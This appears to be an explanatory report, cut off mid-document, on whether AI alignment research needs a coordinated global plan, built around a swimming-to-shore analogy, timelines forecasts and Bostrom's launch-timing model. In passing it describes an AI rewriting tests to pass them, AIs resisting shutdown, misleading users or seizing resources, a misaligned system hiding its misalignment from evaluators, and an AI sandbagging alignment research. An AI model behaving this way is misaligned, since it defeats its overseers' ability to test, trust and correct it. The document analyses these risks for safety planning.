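# Does AI alignment research need a coordinated global plan? The question and the swimming-to-shore analogy

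## What would a global plan for alignment research be?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A global plan for it would set out who must do what, in what order and under what conditions, and the main actors would have to accept it. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the world needs such a plan. Supporters think that a civilisation about to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did or more, should decide beforehand what research it needs. Opponents answer that a global plan is unachievable or would do harm. The swimming-to-shore analogy compares humanity to a swimmer who has to reach land and can choose only how to swim.

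In this report, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The AI transition is the period from today's AI to a stable world where either superintelligence exists or humanity has securely decided against building it.

### What alignment has to achieve, and by when

In a small example of misalignment, a user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests instead. A person can notice this and fix it. The larger worry is AI systems that people could no longer correct. In the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the bad outcome a "loss of control", in which AIs resist shutdown, mislead their users or take resources that nobody granted them, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. This could happen without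 a coordinated takeover, because many AIs with different aims could go wrong separately, and even fight one another, and still hold all the power between them.

Carlsmith describes three ways to escape this. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or under very tight restrictions. They *solve* it if they build the agents and can safely use their main abilities. His definition of solving doesn't require that every later, stronger system be safe, that safety last forever, or that a careful developer be able to keep up with a reckless one. He expects the first safe superintelligences to help with those harder goals. A plan based on his view would leave humans much less to finish than one that required permanent safety before anyone built superintelligence.

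A global plan for alignment research should have a deadline, because work that arrives after the point of no return would be too late to use. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines this as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to eliminate humans outright, or AI might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that developers cannot count on tests to warn them in time, because a capable and misaligned system may realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to.

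Humans may not have to do all the work themselves. Alexander hopes that the least capable AI able to solve alignment will arrive before any AI able to bring about the point of no return. People would then only have to get that far and check the AI's results. He sees two main ways for this to fail. Alignment is partly philosophical, so AI may be worse at it than at tasks with plentiful training data, and a misaligned AI might deliberately do the research badly. He guesses that having a really good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power, rather than a mediocre and hurried one, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. He admits that he does not understand the techniques well enough to have grasped all their flaws. If his guess is anywhere near right, how the research is organised matters a good deal.

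### Five things people call a plan

The loosest kind of plan is a shared list of problems. Researchers agree on what they need to find out, such as how to tell whether a model is lying, and each works on whichever problems look tractable.

A roadmap adds an order for the work. Alexander describes such an order for the 2030s, though as a forecast rather than a plan. In his forecast, automated researchers about as good as top humans start with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because it needs less philosophy than other branches. They develop probes that detect deception. If the probes are good enough, people can trust stronger systems to do the remaining research, so it wouldn't make sense to reverse the stages.

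A division of labour specifies who works on what. Kokotajlo wants people who understand hardware to build devices that verify what a data centre is doing, and policy specialists to work on chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on the share of computing power that companies spend on research. Even with a list and a roadmap, a field without a division of labour may have several teams working on a fashionable problem and none on a dull one.

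A branching plan says in advance what will happen under each of several possible developments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has at least one such branch. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. The weakness is that it is hard to tell when the threshold has been reached. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, then spent eleven weeks inside the company and estimated that the pace of improvement was about twice that of a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating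 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR took the report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

A binding agreement commits parties that do not trust one another and gives them ways to check compliance. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes one that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would begin it, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. An agreement to slow development gives researchers more time but doesn't determine how they use it, so Plan A also includes a staged alignment strategy.

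### Who could hold a plan

Three groups could hold any of these, and each controls different things. Researchers and funders choose topics and grants. AI companies decide what to train, how carefully to test it and when to release it. They also have the systems that matter most, which outside researchers cannot study without access. METR's evidence from Anthropic, for example, included three internal models better than any the public had seen. States can compel companies and sign treaties, but they cannot produce research results, such as interpretability findings, by passing laws.

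People talk past each other when they mix up the kinds of plan and the groups that might hold them. Alexander describes a debate among safety advocates over whether alignment or a pause (a deliberate halt in the development of more capable AI) is more important. Suppose a campaigner for a pause says humanity has no plan for superintelligence, meaning no binding agreement between states. An alignment researcher replies that the field has plenty of plans, meaning problem lists and roadmaps held by researchers, and that no committee should pick the winning approach. Both can be right because they mean different things by "plan".

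Alexander dislikes the debate because a pause would give alignment work more time, so the best outcomes include both. He also doubts that the two compete for money. AI safety funders, he writes, have enough money that arguments about grants are about something else, such as the harm a cause might do to a funder's reputation. This is an observer's impression, and he gives no figures. If he is right, the case for a plan has to rest on how it would use people and time, because dividing the budget better would gain little.

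### Serial and parallel work

Calendar time deserves separate treatment because some work does not go faster when more people join. If twelve models each need a month of testing by one researcher, the work is parallel, and twelve researchers can finish in a month what would take one researcher a year. The work is serial if a team needs three training runs of four months each and cannot design one run until it has seen the results of the last. That job takes a year however many people are on the team.

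Most projects contain both. If a project has *s* months of serial work and *p* person-months of work that divides perfectly, then *n* people need

T(n) = s + p/n months.

If a project has six months of serial work and twelve person-months of parallel work, one person needs 18 months to finish it, four people need nine, and twelve people need seven. Adding more people can't bring the total below six months.

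Much of Kokotajlo's pessimism concerns the serial term. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design, and these delays add up. Safety measures that use extra computing power may also make training runs longer. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did it.

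His estimate changes if developers first obtain trustworthy human-level AI researchers. A billion of these, thinking at a hundred times human speed, might plausibly finish in a few years. Having a billion copies raises *n*, which helps only with parallel work, while faster thinking also shortens serial steps that consist of thinking. Neither shortens an experiment that has to run for four months on the available hardware.

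Forecasters of AI progress face the same difficulty. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead allows for serial bottlenecks that the group's mathematical model may have missed. He does this by giving each simulated future a 25% chance of a required gap of at least six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts.

### How much time forecasters think there is

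Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, and forecasters do not all use the same level. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines three milestones. The Automated Coder arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

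The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this panel, AGI must surpass a top-10% professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question about a "weakly general" system and a stricter one about the "first general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stricter question on a prediction market, the system must, among other things, have robotic skills and reliably pass a two-hour adversarial conversation test with text, images and audio.

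| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Same group | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027; middle range September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030; middle range March 2028 to October 2036 |
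| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

Definitions explain some of this spread, since a question that includes robotics should get a later answer. But the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of skill. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much skill as the panel's AGI, although the panel adds a limit on cost. Yet the AI Futures Project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI roughly even odds before 2028, while the panel's median for AGI is 2050.

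Some of it may be due to timing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which came out on 5 November, after both of the other forecasts. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take a good part of it on trust. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

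Metaculus forecasts were already moving earlier too. In June 2026 the medians were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the first general system, and by late October the latter date had moved more than two years earlier. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to discount the 2050 median, but a panel that misjudged eighteen months of progress is not necessarily wrong by twenty years in its long-range forecast.

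None of these milestones is the point of no return. Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI and a 50% chance that it comes within ten. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is far more worried. In a comment in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he fears that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

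Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Given this uncertainty, he considers a plan bad if it relies on more time than the short forecasts allow, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. If each step of a research programme takes four months and must follow the last, the programme can complete three steps between December 2026 and the end of 2027, but almost seventy before 2050.

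## What does the swimming-to-shore analogy say?

In the swimming-to-shore analogy, humanity is far from land and floating helps only for a while, so the remaining choices are how fast to swim and in which direction. Searches of AI safety forums, personal blogs and interview transcripts found no canonical text of the analogy, so what follows is a reconstruction.

### What each element stands for

The swimmer represents humanity, particularly the people who build AI, study its safety or make rules for it. These people have different aims, but the analogy starts by treating them as a single decision-maker that makes one choice at a time.

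In the analogy, the water is the AI transition, and it holds several dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges that very fast AI progress would bring, covers takeover by misaligned AI, takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, and new weapons such as drone swarms. Alignment research deals mainly with the first. Even if an AI does exactly what its user intends, a dictator could use it to rule everyone else. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence will confer, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than an AI getting out of control. If he is right, a swimmer who prepares only for misalignment is unprepared for the main danger.

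The shore is the stable world at the end of the transition. How far away it is depends partly on what counts as reaching it. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment puts it closer than one that requires permanent safety would. A comment on *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an essay about intermediate goals, describes the endgame as a state where AI risk is negligible for good, or for long enough to plan. The essay's list of waystations includes a global pause and automated alignment researchers. In the analogy, a pause is a rock where the swimmer can rest before going on.

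Distance is the amount of alignment work still to do, and people easily confuse it with speed. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, a blog post about AI capabilities, objects that people usually describe AI progress by its rate alone. They picture a speedboat on a lake or a tired man in a rowboat, while the post proposes a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which moves fast but has a long way to go. The post was written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, so its view that AI still has far to go is now weak evidence. But the same confusion is possible in alignment research, where a run of good results would not show that the field was nearly finished.

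The shore also has no exact boundary. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on forecasting AI, compares people who talk about AGI to hikers looking at a distant mountain that rises into the clouds. The essay holds that the term is still useful even if people can't say in which year AI crossed their own threshold. Similarly, a swimmer can steer by a coastline without knowing exactly where the water ends. A comment under the essay warns that such milestones become much less useful as they get closer, which is a problem for any plan that has to define when the swim is over.

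Strength is the swimmer's resources, such as researchers' time, computing power, money and political attention. Heading is the choice of what to work on, both within alignment research and between strategies. Weather is what the swimmer cannot control, and its most important part is a storm that makes further swimming useless, which stands for the point of no return. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, its author says the main reason to forecast transformative AI is that people want to know how long they have to solve alignment or pause AI development before such a point.

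### What follows from the picture

A swimmer who regrets getting into the water is still in it. Likewise, if AI development will continue whatever anyone does, debating whether humanity should have started it takes up attention and changes nothing. Many people reject that premise. *The Problem*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that governments must halt development. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. If governments can halt development, people should call for them to do so, as a swimmer should shout to a nearby boat.

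Panicking about AI timelines can waste effort, just as panicking in the water wastes a swimmer's strength. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who give up workable projects because the best returns might not come until 2029, then spend months looking for faster projects that usually turn out to be worse. The post attributes this to a mistaken belief that work counts only if it is complete by the median forecast date. Suppose a project would produce one unit of useful results in its first year, two in its second and four in its third, and the median forecast falls at the end of the second year. Someone who abandons the project because it can't be finished by then gives up the three units it would have produced and an even chance of having time to produce more.

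But some projects don't produce results along the way. A device that verifies what a data centre is doing, for example, is of little use half-built. The deadline does matter for this kind of work, so someone who changes course because of a forecast may be acting sensibly.

A swimmer's direction matters as much as their speed. *AGI Ruin*, which argues that the basic challenge of alignment is too difficult as things stand, claims that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. On this view, the field lacks the right direction, and more effort in the wrong one would not make up for that.

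Researchers may not know whether they are heading in the right direction. In the 2020 talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a researcher then at MIRI gave his own research about a 50% chance of being "the good kind", assuming the earlier steps in his argument held. He also argued for choosing a direction early, using the example of engineers who need a flawless operating system for an autonomous satellite that will carry nuclear weapons for forty years. Some decisions about how to write the software make it drastically easier or harder to prove the system secure, and it is much better to make those decisions at the start.

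In the same talk, the speaker also made a case for waiting. He could not name a clear example of anyone usefully solving a technical problem twenty years in advance. He also thought that many safety researchers would value work done in the year AGI arrives five or ten times as much as work done in 2020. In the analogy, swimmers see the shore better when they are close to it, so perhaps they should save their strength for the end. This argument was stronger in 2020, when researchers had to guess what advanced systems would look like, than it is now that they can run experiments on them.

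A swimmer can also go the wrong way. Nielsen thinks much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In the analogy, such work carries the swimmer out to sea or brings the storm closer, so more effort would make things worse.

The longer swimmers stay in the water, the more they tire and the longer they are exposed to its hazards. *Superwisdom must emerge before superhuman AI*, a LessWrong post, takes this point to an extreme. It argues that delay lengthens the period in which partially capable systems may exist without matching wisdom, so the safest course is to race through. It proposes moving resources from safety measures based on constraint to the pursuit of "Superwisdom". This works only if a developer who races ends up with a wise AI, which people who worry about misalignment doubt. Few people in the field would go this far, but the post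 shows how easily someone can use a true statement about exposure to argue for haste.

Swimmers towing the same raft need to agree on a heading. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, describes two headings that people in AI safety have chosen. Plan 1 is to seek international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence, so that humanity can build it safely later. Plan 2 is to try to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues. According to the post, people are likely to favour Plan 1 if they think superintelligence built under race conditions would probably be catastrophic, and Plan 2 if they think a little safety effort would be enough, or at least easier than an international slowdown.

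The disagreement about which way to swim is partly a disagreement about how far there is to swim, and the swimmers may be unable to settle one without the other. The post also notes that people are more connected to others who share their views, so each camp could agree on a direction without persuading the other. Still, some alignment research serves both plans, because Plan 1 also ends with aligned superintelligence.

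### A toy model of pace and heading

A simple calculation shows how much these inferences depend on one another. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study.

Suppose that staying afloat takes *a* units of effort per unit of time, at any speed. Moving takes more. The drag of water rises roughly with the square of speed, so the effort per unit of time needed to overcome it rises with the cube. At speed *v* the swimmer therefore spends

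effort per unit of time = a + bv³,

where *b* sets how expensive it is to hurry. A swimmer at speed *v* takes 1/v units of time to cover one unit of distance, which gives

effort per unit of distance = a/v + bv².

The term a/v is the cost of being in the water, and it falls as the swimmer speeds up. The term bv² is the cost of haste, and it rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −a/v² + 2bv, equals zero:

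v = (a/2b)^(1/3).

With a = 1 and b = 4, the best speed is 0.5. If the swimmer has 12 units of strength and swims straight for the shore in calm water, the results are as follows.

| Speed | Effort per unit of distance | Distance covered with strength 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.4 |

Swimming at twice the best speed cuts the distance a swimmer can cover by 40%, and swimming at half the best speed cuts it by about 30%. In calm water, the best speed doesn't depend on how far away the shore is or how strong the swimmer is, so a swimmer can choose it without knowing either.

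A swimmer who keeps the best speed but heads 60 degrees away from the direct line to a long, straight shore gets only half as much closer with each stroke, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. With a strength of 12, this swimmer still swims 4 units but gets only 2 units closer to shore. The panicking swimmer who goes twice as fast in the right direction gets 2.4 units closer, and so does better than the calm one.

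Smaller errors in direction reduce progress much less. A swimmer who is 30 degrees off still gets about 3.5 units closer to shore, and at 10 degrees off the loss is less than 2%. An error has to reach about 53 degrees to lose as much progress as swimming at double the best speed. If research directions behaved like this, researchers would gain a lot by agreeing on a rough direction, but very little by arguing over the last few degrees.

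The loss is similar when two equally strong swimmers tow one raft, one heading 60 degrees to the left of the direct line to shore and the other 60 degrees to the right. Their sideways efforts cancel, and each contributes only half of what they could. If they swim separately, neither holds the other back. They might even choose to spread out if nobody knows where the shore is and only one of them needs to find it.

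### What a deadline changes

Suppose a storm arrives at time 4 and drowns anyone still in the water. If the shore is 3 units away, a swimmer going at the speed that takes the least effort would need 6 units of time and would have covered only 2 units of distance when the storm hit. To arrive in time, the swimmer has to go at a speed of 0.75. This takes 10.75 units of effort instead of 9, but a swimmer with strength 12 can manage that, so hurrying is the right decision here.

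If the shore is 4 units away, the swimmer would need a speed of 1 to reach it before the storm arrives at time 4. That swim would take 20 units of effort, but the swimmer has only 12, enough to cover at most about 3.17 units in that time. Without the storm, the same swimmer would have just enough strength to reach land.

Some swimmers who could not reach shore by trying harder can reach it if the storm comes later. If it arrives at time 5 instead of 4, a shore 3.5 units away comes within reach, with an effort of about 11.9. A shore 4 units away comes within reach if the storm arrives at time 8, because doubling the time cuts the effort for that swim from 20 to 12. In AI safety, a pause in capability development might have the same effect, provided that alignment research continued during it. Such a pause gives the swimmer more calm weather, which is different from the rest on a rock described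 earlier.

The deadline also leaves less room for error in heading. In calm water, a swimmer with strength 12 can be as much as 41 degrees off course and still reach a shore 3 units away. If the storm comes at time 4, the limit is about 19 degrees. In this model, direction matters more when there is less time, although people sometimes take short timelines as a reason to stop discussing direction and get on with the work.

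The swimmer doesn't actually know how far away the shore is or when the storm will come. Suppose the shore is either 3 or 4 units away and the storm comes at either time 4 or time 8. The swimmer has 12 units of strength and must choose between speeds of 0.5 and 0.75.

| | Storm at time 4 | Storm at time 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shore 3 units away | Only speed 0.75 succeeds | Both succeed |
| Shore 4 units away | Neither succeeds | Only speed 0.5 succeeds |

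The faster swimmer survives if the shore is near and the storm comes early. But if the shore is far and the storm comes late, this swimmer runs out of strength before the storm arrives. So an early storm justifies hurrying only if the shore is close enough for hurrying to help.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives real cases where the right pace depends on the deadline. Outreach to high-school and college students seems much less valuable if transformative AI comes in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for building an AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time. Someone who plans only for 2027 would drop both. The forecasts described earlier run from 2027 to 2050, so a field that dropped all such work would be betting heavily on the early end.

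A near shore does not guarantee safety either. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a scenario in which alignment is fairly easy but companies still rush to superintelligence before doing the work, because they fear a competitor or because a chief executive wants power. In the toy model, reaching a shore 1 unit away takes only 3 units of effort in calm water. If the storm comes at time 0.5, the swimmer has to go at speed 2, which takes 16.5 units, more than the swimmer has. The post adds that no frontier AI company has credibly shown that it would do the right thing when the time came.

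Unlike real weather, the storm is partly caused by some of the swimmers. In an example from the 2020 talk, an unaligned AI costs $10 billion to build, an aligned one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. The aligned AI would then reach $10 billion about 3.3 years after the unaligned one did. The speaker thought it more likely that alignment would simply take about three extra years, and he doubted that careful developers would have that much of a lead. A careful developer could therefore swim at a sensible pace in a good direction and still drown in a storm that a careless one caused.

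### Which quantities have counterparts in AI safety

The model uses single numbers for things that people in AI safety can measure only partly or not at all.

| Quantity | What it stands for | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (*v*) | How fast alignment research progresses | Only loosely, since more papers need not mean more progress |
| Cost of staying afloat (*a*) | Upkeep and risk for each further month of transition | Salaries yes, risk only by guesswork |
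| Cost of haste (*b*) | Mistakes, skipped checks and idle staff | For single projects |
| Strength | Researchers, computing power, money, political attention | Mostly, but not in one unit |
| Distance | Alignment work still to do | No |
| Heading | Research directions and overall strategy | Mostly in hindsight |
| Date of the storm | Point of no return | Forecasters try, and disagree widely |

The extra effort a swimmer needs to go faster has a fairly good counterpart in projects. Take the earlier project with six months of serial work and twelve person-months of parallel work, and suppose that everyone stays on the payroll until it ends. One person uses 18 person-months, four people use 36 and twelve people use 84, although the last eight people save only two months. Each further month saved takes more person-months than the last, much as drag makes each increase in speed take more effort.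 But the project can never take less than its six months of serial work, while a swimmer in the model can always go a little faster with more effort.

Distance and heading fit alignment research much less well. Nobody has a unit for measuring the work that remains, and the field may not learn how much there was until it has finished. An angle also requires a known destination. Two researchers can agree that their approaches differ but have no way to tell whether they differ by 10 degrees or 60, or which approach points at the shore. This weakens the model's conclusion that rough agreement is enough, because the conclusion holds for small errors and the field can't yet tell which of its errors are small.

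Strength is the most misleading of the seven, because in the model it is a fixed store that runs down. Researchers do get tired and funders lose patience, but researchers also learn, and a field can recruit. AI may change a field's strength even more than learning and recruitment do. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* claims that every AI company's alignment plan depends on using AI to solve alignment, and raises the concern that nobody knows how hard the problem is.

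In the model, good AI help would mostly reduce *b*, which sets how much effort haste adds. If *b* fell from 4 to 0.5, the best speed would double to 1 and each unit of distance would take 1.5 units of effort. The swimmer could then reach the shore 4 units away just as the storm arrived at time 4, using 6 units of effort instead of 20. But the model leaves out a link that exists in AI development between the swimmer's abilities and the date of the storm. An AI that can do years of alignment research in months can probably speed up capabilities research too, which would bring the storm forward.

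## Does the analogy hold: is the transition unavoidable, and does it end?

The swimming-to-shore analogy assumes that humanity has to swim, that it has no say over when the storm comes, and that there is land to reach. Each assumption has serious critics, and what a plan for alignment research has to achieve depends on which assumptions are correct.

### Can humanity stay out of the water?

People who think superintelligence is inevitable usually argue from competition. Companies in more than one country already build frontier AI. The cost of building a system with given abilities is falling, so more groups can afford one each year, and the rewards in money and military power are enormous. If one developer stops, the others carry on, and the one that stopped only loses influence over the result. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, adds that transformative technologies have consistently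 spread once somebody developed them, and that AI so far looks the same. According to Nielsen, many people conclude that they should ride out the transition, work on alignment and hope that AI will help with everything else.

But Casper's pattern concerns technologies that already exist, and the record on whether people build a technology in the first place is mixed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed technologies that people have held back even though somebody stood to gain from each. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of babies, nuclear power, geoengineering and a strep A vaccine that American regulators barred from human trials for decades. In the 1970s biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. Restraint often happened without a treaty.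 Nielsen's more recent example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work.

Few people stood to get rich from mirror bacteria. Nuclear power did have money behind it, but some countries kept building reactors while others stopped. None of the technologies on Grace's list offered its developer as much as superintelligence seems to. So the list is good evidence that strong incentives don't make a technology inevitable, but weak evidence that humanity could do without superintelligence forever. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes the second point in a reply to Casper, saying that never building it is an option in principle but that forever is a very long time.

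A plan for alignment research doesn't require a permanent halt to AI development, and the best-known advocates of a halt aren't seeking one. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for no superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go into more detail in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper discussed at length below, they want nations to ban advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Carlsmith quotes a similar position from MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, in which people first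 enhance human intelligence and the smarter humans then work out alignment.

In the analogy, MIRI wants the swimmer to climb out, train for a long time and swim later. Nielsen and Carlsmith see risks in the training, which stands for enhancing human intelligence. Nielsen expects smarter humans to find dangerous technologies faster too. Carlsmith thinks people have felt safe around other humans largely because no individual has had a realistic chance of taking over, so enhanced humans who had that chance might not be safe either.

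A ban could restrict large data centres, which may be a bottleneck for AI much as fissile material may be for home-made nuclear weapons. Nielsen mentions that at least two people have worked out plausible designs for such weapons, and suggests that perhaps nobody has built one because fissile material is so hard to get. The data-centre bottleneck would weaken if algorithms kept improving. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares include algorithms in their ban. It is uncertain whether rival states would agree to such a treaty and keep it. For alignment research, a weaker version of the premise is more useful: the transition is probably hard to put off for very long, and even a delay of several years could change who survives it.

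### What does more time buy?

Developers largely control the timing of the transition through what they spend on training and when they release the results. Bostrom divides the time before launch into the wait until AGI is technically ready and any pause between that point and full deployment. Technical difficulty and competition mostly determine the length of the wait, but he thinks the pause may be more a matter of deliberate choice.

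Extra time is more valuable for serial work than for parallel work. The project described earlier takes twelve people seven months or six people eight months. An extra month can therefore replace six researchers, and money to hire them would have had much the same effect. But if the deadline comes before the six months of serial work are over, only more time helps.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Afterwards they can study the AGI itself, and perhaps use it to help. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5% a year before AGI, and at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after it. Those 3.6 months would cut the risk by about 30%, which would take seven years at the earlier rate.

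Bostrom assumed these rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. The burst also happens only if researchers can learn from a system that may already be dangerous. Yudkowsky has long argued that methods that worked on systems too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first system that can.

### How long should people wait? Bostrom's model

During any delay, about 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient will die of the disease. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the patient may not live that long. In the paper, Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that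 the world is a simulation.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching at once or never. He takes remaining life expectancy to be 40 years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

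(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In the next model people can wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let *m₀* be the yearly chance of dying before launch (1/40), *m₁* the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), *P* the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *k* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces *P*. Waiting lowers the risk by *kP* a year. It also costs a yearly chance *m₀*(1 − *P*) of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, less a small allowance *m₁* for the years lived in the meantime. The gain and the cost are equal, and waiting should stop, when

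P = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
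| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because the work doesn't take long. Long waits are best only when progress falls in between and the starting risk is high. Bostrom regards this pattern as robust, but some individual results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the basic model recommends launching at once. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again, but adding moderate risk aversion makes the best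 wait 4.4 years. A policymaker could hardly act on the results for this case without first deciding how much people care about the distant future.

The best time to launch can still be very dangerous. In the version with all three adjustments, if the starting risk is 80% and progress is 1% a year, the best time to launch is after 32 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 58%.

Bostrom then adds the burst of safety progress after AGI to his model. In the scenario above, where AGI is five years away, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice in the model would be to get it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the swimming analogy, this means going fast in open water and slowing down near the rocks.

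Another version of the model, the one most relevant to planning, adds safety tests. Each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by another fifth, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its risk. The decision-maker doesn't know at first how dangerous the system is. In the same five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, because people launch earlier when the results look good. In this version, a plan that adjusts the launch date in response to test results does better than any fixed date. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions.

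He says the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A badly run pause could push development to less careful places, turn into a permanent ban, or end in a sudden leap because hardware and algorithms had kept improving. A leading developer that slows down and uses up its own lead avoids many of these problems, but he notes that leads are now months long.

### Replies to Bostrom
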